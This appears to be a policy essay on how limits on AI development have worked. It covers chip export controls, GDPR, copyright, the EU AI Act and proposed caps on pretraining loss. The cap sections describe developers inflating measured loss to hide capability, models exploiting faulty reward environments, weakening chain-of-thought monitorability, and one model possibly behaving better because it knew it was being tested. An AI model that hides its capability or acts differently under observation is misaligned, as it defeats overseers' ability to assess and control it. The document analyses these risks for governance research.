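Some developers learned to do more with each chip. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model made up of many small networks called experts, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek also used less precise numbers for much of the arithmetic and wrote software to work around the H800 chip's slow connections to other chips. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen cited the company's figure of 2,788,000 chip-hours for training. At $2 an hour, this comes to about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments.

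Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* credits the controls for DeepSeek's methods, because engineers who couldn't get unlimited computing power had to look for alternatives. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund whose staff were already experienced in intensive optimisation, as Allen points out, and American developers also build mixture-of-experts models because they are cheaper to run. DeepSeek might have built something similar even with all the chips it wanted. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

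Other companies moved their training abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate that rented foreign chips provided 23% of China's computing power in 2026. About two thirds of this rental demand was in South-East Asia, so the region supplied roughly 15% of China's total. Some of this computing would be there anyway, since Alibaba and ByteDance have many customers in the region.

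Smugglers also supplied computing hardware to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced other probable routes, including purchases by universities.

Chinese chips have been the weakest substitute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Garcia Herrero puts two leading Chinese chips 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100 in performance. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) attributes this gap to the restrictions on chipmaking machines, without which China's main chipmaker would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 and might now be second only to Taiwan's TSMC in advanced chips. CSIS's *China’s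 Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* emphasises that the controls sped up China's effort to supply itself. Both could be true, because a country can try much harder and still produce less than it would have with the best machines.

### What studies can attribute to the controls

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines the weeks around four American policy events between 2022 and 2024. It measures how often programmers copied projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, since a copy suggests that someone means to use or change the software. Copying of language-model projects rose by 0.143 copies per project per week in China and by 0.012 in the US, a difference of about one copy per project every eight weeks.

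This evidence is weaker than it looks. Jin and colleagues inferred the country from the time of day and assigned everything before 6 p.m. to China. GitHub's records use Coordinated Universal Time, so these hours also include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. One of the four events, the tightening of the controls on 2 December 2024, came about three weeks before DeepSeek released V3, which would have attracted copying anyway.

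Jin and colleagues also found that the number of Chinese papers on efficiency, such as model compression, grew relative to the American number after 2022. But Chinese AI research was growing in general. Suppose each country published 1,000 AI papers, 100 of them on efficiency, and China then doubled its output with the same mix of topics. The gap in efficiency papers would rise from zero to 100 even if no Chinese researcher had changed direction. Jin and colleagues describe their findings as associations, and the data support little more than that.

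The controls' effect on speed is just as uncertain. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that they had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, though they may have made it harder to serve many users. A year later CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched an OpenAI model about six months older. It is unclear how much of that lag the controls caused, because without them Chinese developers might have been level or a year behind. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Chinese developers also have far less capital than their American rivals.

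The rule on renting chips may have a larger effect. Chan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. If the delay is long, that may mean earlier controls did little to slow training mainly because companies could rent chips abroad.

The controls may also make their own effects harder for outsiders to study. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that Chinese owners now disclose less about their machines, perhaps to avoid American scrutiny.

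### Whether Chinese models became safer

A method that needs fewer chips makes a capability cheaper for everyone, including people who want to misuse it. Chinese developers have increasingly published their models' weights. A company short of chips has an extra reason to publish them, because customers can then run the model on their own hardware. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a laboratory from publishing weights it already has.

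Government testers have examined some of these models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, though it seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models. British and American testers then tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, on a simulated network attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

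The models most capable of attacks were still American, but their developers can monitor customers and cut them off. Nobody can do that with weights that people have already downloaded. If the controls pushed Chinese developers from closed models to open ones, this could be harmful substitution. But open release also wins customers abroad and has the Chinese government's support, so many of these developers would probably have chosen it anyway.

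### American companies adopt Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier, and finds no American open-weight model that competes at the same price.

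The chairs attribute the low prices to state subsidies and say Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, gaining much of their own models' ability that way. They also say anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing. They wrote the report to argue for tougher policy, and some of their evidence is classified. Their account of why companies chose the models is easier to believe because it doesn't depend on a hidden motive.

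The controls restricted what China could buy but not what it could sell to American customers, who already use foreign substitutes. A cap on American developers alone would therefore run into the problem that Hemous found with one-sided climate policy.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US has also applied export controls to American models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners working legally in the US as well as customers abroad. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 1 July it restored international access to the more widely used model, with tighter guardrails.

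OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports an analysis that calls this a licensing system in practice, although a June 2026 presidential order had described early government access to new models as voluntary.

The order kept the more widely used model from customers abroad for less than three weeks and left Anthropic free to continue its research. That was enough time to tighten a filter but not to try a different design. There is no public measurement of how much harm the new guardrails prevented. Withholding a model may also do little to delay the release of comparable ones. According to the House chairs, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about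 as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

### Data protection law and the direction of innovation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It requires a legal basis for using personal data and restricts its reuse for new purposes, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Economists have had more success measuring its effects because it took effect on a single date and affected European companies most.

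Mert Demirer and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider to study how companies responded to the GDPR, the EU's data privacy law. European companies cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to similar American companies, as if the law had made data 20% more expensive. Data and computing power were strong complements, so companies didn't make up for missing data by computing more. If the same holds for training AI, a limit on data would also reduce demand for chips.

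Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps on Google's app store. About a third disappeared after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. But the law applied to almost every app at once, so the researchers had no clean comparison group.

Two studies examined the direction of innovation. Knut Blind, Crispin Niebel and Christian Rammer surveyed German companies and found a shift from radical to incremental innovation, with little change in the total amount. Carl Benedikt Frey, Giorgio Presidente and Pia Andres studied AI patents and found that inventors moved from methods that need a lot of data towards methods that need less. Total AI patenting declined, and established companies strengthened their position. The patent study is the most direct evidence that a legal limit has redirected AI research, but it is not evidence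 of greater safety, since a model that learns from fewer examples can be as intrusive or dangerous as any other.

Some investment seems to have gone elsewhere. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture capital deals in the EU declined relative to those in the US, and that distant investors pulled back most. Their comparison doesn't measure how much of the money went to American companies, but any that did would make the European loss look larger than it was.

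Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg came closer than the others to measuring harm. They counted the outside companies, such as advertisers, that websites shared visitors' data with. The number fell by 15% in the week after the law took effect, and the market became more concentrated because websites mostly dropped small companies. The overall reduction had disappeared by the end of 2018, so a study that stopped after a month would have missed the reversal.

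The law has also delayed the training of at least one large AI model. In June 2024, Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator objected. Meta began the training in May 2025, after telling users how to opt out.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR against OpenAI, objecting to how it had collected personal data and to its lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users, which gave David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, an unusual chance to study the sudden removal of an AI tool.

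*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. The paper also compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries and found more searches for tools that hide a user's location and more use of Tor, a network that does the same, so many Italians evidently bypassed the block.

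Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 programmers. It found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones completed less routine work. The 50% drop should therefore not count as a reliable estimate of a ban's effect on productivity.

Neither paper examines how the block affected OpenAI's product. The authority had published a list of conditions, and by 28 April OpenAI had met enough of them for service to resume. It added an age check, a fuller privacy notice and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. This conditional limit worked in about four weeks, but its milestone was easy because OpenAI already knew how to build everything on the list. Nobody yet knows how to meet some of the milestones proposed for frontier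 AI.

### Copyright as pressure on training data

Copyright owners have pressured developers through lawsuits. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of millions of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors suing Meta had offered weak evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training without permission would often be illegal.

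Before Alsup's ruling, Anthropic had found a legal substitute for pirated books. It bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. A used book costs perhaps $10, so buying is far cheaper than paying a settlement of $3,000 per book. The court found this method more acceptable, but it is no safer. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but did not require changes to its models.

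Developers have also bought licences. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, which few small developers could pay. Other owners have refused to let developers use their content. Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 websites in 2024 and found that, within a year, restrictions had come to cover about 5% of the text in one widely used collection and 28% of its most actively maintained sources. The study measured stated restrictions, which developers don't always follow.

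Some developers now use more synthetic text or more reinforcement learning, but they would have done this anyway as they ran short of good human writing. No study has separated the effect of the limits from the effect of this shortage. Frontier developers have not switched to training only on openly licensed text.

Copyright limits on AI training also depend on where the training takes place. Getty Images dropped its main claim about training from its British lawsuit against Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. A developer could choose a training location to avoid the law, though this case doesn't prove that Stability AI did.

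### The EU AI Act and its computing threshold

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned companies in the EU from using AI for social scoring, building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, or inferring the emotions of employees and pupils except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. Research on a system before its release is largely exempt, so a company may still develop a method whose main use is illegal. There are no good estimates yet of whether the bans have reduced such research.

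Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers may still build such a model, but they must assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that American rules on computing power rest on the idea that larger training runs are the key to greater capability, and that reasoning models undermine this idea. DeepSeek shows the difficulty. A common approximation for the computing used in pretraining is

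calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

For V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before answering. This took about a twentieth as much chip time as training V3, so R1 remained far below the threshold. Yet it rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics and coding.

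Reasoning models also do better when they can write more before answering. That computing happens after training, so a developer can improve results without adding to the total that the Act counts. The European Commission can still designate a smaller model as risky or change the threshold, but it then has to judge the model's abilities directly, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

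In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators favor computing power and model size because they are easy to define and measure, but that these are often poor proxies for harm, which depends on how people use a model. They would regulate uses instead. This approach would suit hiring or medical advice better than dangers that arise inside a laboratory before anyone has a use for the model.

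### Which of the four outcomes occurred

| Limit | What followed | Evidence about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Relocation of training; delay in Chinese chipmaking; possibly harmful substitution through open weights | Tests of a few models, with no comparison to what developers would have built otherwise |
| June 2026 order | Delay of under three weeks for the more widely used model | None, although Anthropic tightened its guardrails |
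| GDPR | Less use of data; a shift to data-saving AI; some loss of investment | A count of data sharing by websites, which soon recovered |
| Italian block | Brief delay; users went around it | None, although OpenAI added privacy and age checks |
| Copyright | Bought and licensed text in place of some pirated text | None |
| AI Act | No reliable estimate yet | None |

Of the observed effects, relocation and delay have the strongest evidence, partly because researchers can count data centres, deals and days. The closest examples of a switch to a safer alternative are data-saving AI and lawfully bought books, but nobody has shown that either is less dangerous than what it replaced. In the Italian and Anthropic cases, developers added precautions to their existing products instead of looking for another design.

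Almost none of these studies measured safety; they counted patents, papers, apps, investments or lines of code. CAISI and its British counterpart could now run the same safety tests, repeatedly over time, on models from developers bound by a limit and from developers not bound by it. They could not have done this for the original chip controls in October 2022, because neither organisation existed then and language models were too weak for most of the tests to be informative.

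## Expert arguments about proposed caps on AI training

No developer has yet had to work under a cap on how capable its models may become, so experts are still debating what effects one would have. Most of the debate took place over two weeks in late 2026. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits on training. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published an analysis on 2 December, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied two days later.

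OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project all have a stake in the outcome. A cap would restrain OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competitors, and the AI Futures Project has its own plan for slowing AI down. They also have little data, mainly the two companies' measurements of their own models.

### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in AI only harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. He therefore wants developers to track progress by pretraining loss:

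loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A model that always predicted the correct token with certainty would score zero. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the scores of OpenAI's models have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 0.761, gives it about 47%.

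Loss has some advantages as a basis for a limit. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and it keeps falling after models score near the top of the usual tests. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model may develop dangerous behaviour.

In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November. At the recent pace Cotra and Denain calculated, 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

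However, Pachocki did not say that the first limit should be at 0.70 or when it should start. It would be hard to choose a level on scientific grounds. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### How the condition could reward safety research

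The cap on loss would lift once developers reached a milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for these monitors to read. The cap would keep the monitors from becoming less useful while researchers built a better tool.

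The condition would also make safety research valuable to people who care only about the next product. But if meeting the milestone lifts the limit for everyone at once, each developer has a reason to wait for the others to meet it. Suppose ending the limit a month sooner would earn each of five developers an extra $1 billion, and one of them could achieve this by spending $2 billion on monitoring research. The five together would earn an extra $5 billion, but the one that paid for the research would lose $1 billion overall.

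Developers could avoid this by sharing the cost. Alternatively, each could be required to pass the milestone separately, giving the first to pass a temporary monopoly on the market for stronger models. That is a much bigger prize, but it would give the winner a reason to keep its safety method secret from rivals.

Neither arrangement can work until someone defines the milestone. In 1970, the US Congress could require new cars to cut emissions by about 90%, and engineers knew how to measure those emissions. Nobody can measure how well a model is understood in the same way, and Pachocki did not say who would judge whether the milestone had been met. If developers could decide for themselves that a new monitor was good enough, the easiest way to end the limit would be to build one that looked impressive. A demanding judge, though, might never be satisfied. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's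 post, doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe.

OpenAI employees who defended the post said it wasn't yet a specific proposal. Many of these gaps may be details that Pachocki left for the industry to negotiate.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures and released Anthropic's in return. He agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit, because it doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning.

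The best account of his figures in the press is in Chinese, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan scored models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

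A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. (Each company measures loss on its own data, so Anthropic's 0.279 is not comparable with OpenAI's figures.)

This is the best evidence in the debate, and it comes partly from OpenAI's own numbers. Don't Worry About the Vase finds the same pattern over a longer period, with little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the industry had frozen loss at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of the progress it made through the end of 2025.

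A cap might matter more now, since pretraining has sped up. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Ivanov fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's capability score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have remained, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. On these figures, progress that would otherwise take developers one year would take nearly two.

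Ivanov calls this the most that a cap could achieve, because the developers in the sample were also free to improve pretraining, and under a cap they would put more effort into everything else. But the result could also understate a cap's effect, because some open-weight developers train on the outputs of stronger closed models. If a cap slowed those models too, progress at a fixed loss would probably be slower than in the sample. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies at all.

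### Making the loss look worse

Developers could also evade a cap by inflating a model's measured loss so that it appears less capable than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every word containing Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would spot that trick, but a milder version also works. Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a billion to a set of tokens that make up 1% of ordinary text. Each of those tokens has a loss of −ln(10⁻⁹), or about 20.7, so together they raise the average loss by about 0.2. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then have a measured loss of about 0.90, roughly the same as GPT-4o.

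Kaplan lists methods that would look more innocent, such as changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, or training the model partly on something other than predicting the next token. None of these has to weaken the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company has almost no commercial reason to avoid raising it. To lower the finished model's score, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about how well the model performs, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie.

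It may also be unclear what counts as gaming a cap. Larsen and colleagues ask how a judge should treat a company that switches to predicting several tokens at once, which it might do for good reasons. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to reveal any abilities the company has hidden.

Even if companies report their losses honestly, a cap needs a common unit. Suppose two equally good models both have a loss of 1.2 per word, but one splits the average word into 1.2 tokens and the other into 1.6. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, so a cap that forbids losses below 0.8 per token would stop only the second. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a cap on loss per token would treat the companies differently. This problem, at least, is easy to solve, and Ivanov's comparison already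 adjusts for it.

### Whether more reinforcement learning would be more dangerous

A cap on pretraining that left reinforcement learning unrestricted would give companies a reason to take a smaller pretrained model and train it much harder on tasks. Kaplan thinks this would be the more dangerous way to build a capable system, which would make the cap a case of harmful substitution. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring in one is wrong, intense training teaches the model to exploit the mistake. Kaplan links some recent misbehaviour to faulty environments.

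He also published results from an automated test of misaligned behaviour, in which a lower score is better. The four models went through post-training together, and the list runs from the weakest pretrained model to the strongest:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan infers that a stronger pretrained model learns more from alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

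Another weakness is that the four models differ in the strength of their pretraining, whereas the argument is about what happens when a company does more reinforcement learning. A developer could test this directly by giving copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning, until some matched a stronger model in ability, and then comparing how all the models behaved. Anthropic and OpenAI could both do this with models they already have.

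Pachocki's concern about monitoring also counts against Kaplan's view. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretraining may make models harder to monitor, but replies that the monitoring models can improve at the same time. He considers unlimited reinforcement learning the larger risk. Neither chief scientist has measured both risks on the same scale.

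### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Kaplan also supports a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies wait a set number of days before using a powerful new model for AI research.

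A limit on the finished model's score would remove the incentive to replace pretraining with reinforcement learning, because it would count ability from either source. It would also restrict safer designs such as Scientist AI once they became capable enough. Kaplan hasn't named a level for any of his measures, so his alternative is about as unfinished as Pachocki's proposal.

Kaplan does not think computing power could serve as the limit. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, the threshold in California's and New York's frontier AI laws. Because algorithms have improved so much, he believes a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run.

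### Overhang, with numbers

Larsen and colleagues agree with much of this criticism. They worry more about overhang, because companies could keep inventing better pretraining methods while the cap was in force. Anthropic raised the same problem, according to Lorica.

Suppose a cap stops developers at a loss of 0.70 for a year. Without it, loss would have kept falling by 0.156 a year. During the cap, researchers make discoveries at half the usual rate because they can't test ideas at full scale. At the end of the year, the regulator either removes the cap at once or lowers the minimum permitted loss by 0.156 a year.

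| Months since the cap began | No cap | Cap removed at once | Cap lowered gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Just before 12 | 0.544 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Just after 12 | 0.544 | 0.622 | 0.700 |
| 18 | 0.466 | 0.544 | 0.622 |
| 24 | 0.388 | 0.466 | 0.544 |

When the regulator removes the cap at once, developers make half a year's progress in a single step and remain only half a year behind. Safety researchers get a quiet year and then a sudden jump, with no intermediate models to learn from. Lowering the cap gradually avoids the jump and preserves the whole year's delay, but only for as long as the regulator keeps the cap in force.

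The result depends on how fast people make discoveries during the cap. If discoveries continued at the full rate, removing the cap all at once would cancel the delay as soon as developers had trained a new model. If people made no discoveries, there would be no jump. The table is also based on the assumption that loss can keep falling in a straight line, although loss must have a floor, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where it is.

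Theft makes overhang more serious. In this example, someone who stole the new methods after 12 months could train a model with a loss of 0.622 while everyone who obeyed the rule was still at 0.70.

Larsen and colleagues therefore want to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well as large training runs. Limiting research would be far more intrusive, because inspectors can find a data centre more easily than they can detect work on algorithms.

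### Why the AI Futures Project still supports the cap

Larsen and colleagues considered a simple cap under which developers would train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and improve the rule. The rule does not cover reinforcement learning, which they see as a reason to add further limits.

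Larsen and colleagues also considered crowding out, the possibility that a weak standard takes the place of a better one. A company that had signed up to a loss cap could point to it whenever legislators proposed something stricter. Larsen and colleagues think the benefit of having any real standard probably outweighs this risk, because people could build on it later, but they give no evidence for that. The history of car emissions mildly supports their view, since weaker interim standards kept up the pressure on manufacturers.

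The group prefers a limit on research effort. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an auditor check the figures, and then move computing away from capabilities research. In its illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%. Serving existing models to customers rises from 19% to 51%, while research on other subjects, including safety, rises only from 4% to 11%.

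Someone would have to decide what counts as capabilities research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors restricting some harmless work over letting a company relabel its most important projects to avoid the limits. It exempts narrowly defined safety work so that companies can use their remaining computing for it. It also leaves work that needs little computing unrestricted, so researchers could keep looking for ideas on paper.

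Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an explosive phase of AI-driven progress by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. Their plan also has an overhang, because in their illustration a company that abandoned the limit could more than triple its computing for capabilities research almost at once.

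### Outright prohibition

The bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence. Unlike a conditional cap, such a ban would leave companies no commercial reason to work out how to make a superintelligent system safe, because they could never sell one. They could still profit from making permitted systems more reliable, and from making them more capable, almost to the forbidden level. The bill's separate moratorium would restrain those capability gains only until officials had written their safety rules.

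Another call for prohibition came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This limit is conditional, but a company can't plan its research around conditions that depend on other people's opinions. In September 2025, at the UN General Assembly, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced a call for governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Red lines against particular uses or behaviours would leave most AI research profitable.

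In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and three co-authors make a detailed case for governments to ban superintelligence for 20 years. They argue that nobody knows how to control a system much more intelligent than people, and that companies racing each other will not stop to find out. They would also ban precursors, such as AI that improves other AI or can break out of the computers that confine it, because a regulator can't wait until someone has built a superintelligence. Scientists would use the time to develop powerful systems that stay under human control, partly in an international laboratory. The plan thus relies largely on public institutions for research that the ban would make unprofitable for companies.

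Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued against the October 2025 statement, saying that scientists could hardly prove a superintelligence safe without building one, and that whichever authorised body built it would hold a dangerous monopoly. A version of this objection applies to Miotti's international laboratory, although sharing control among governments would reduce the danger. Opponents of a ban also argue that it would delay medical and scientific advances. That loss would be smaller if Aguirre's tool AI can deliver many of the same advances.

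| Limit | Research that would still pay | Commercial reward for making stronger AI safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on pretraining loss until a milestone | Reinforcement learning, cheaper models, monitoring | Strong if the milestone is clear and developers share the cost |
| Cap on the finished model's capability | Cheaper and more reliable models | Strong only if a safety milestone lifts the cap |
| Cap on computing for capabilities research | Products for customers, ideas that need little computing | Weak, though safety work gets more computing |
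| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Anything below the forbidden level | None for superintelligence itself |

### Whether rivals abroad would have to comply

Neither an agreement among American companies nor an American law would bind a Chinese developer, though the law might cover what the developer sold in the US. Government testers recently found one Chinese model about six months behind a comparable American one. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones kept their pace, a Chinese company would reach the same level in roughly half a year. It would take longer if Chinese developers depend on American models to learn from.

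Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to accept that companies can't solve this by themselves. *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) reports that he was among more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers who asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development.

A treaty would need inspectors who could find forbidden training runs, and better algorithms make those runs harder to find. At 40% of their rated speed, about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do 10^26 calculations in three months. If better methods cut the computing needed by 90%, 3,200 chips would be enough, and a government could hide those much more easily. An international ban that relied on counting chips would therefore have to lower its threshold repeatedly, or restrict research on algorithms too.
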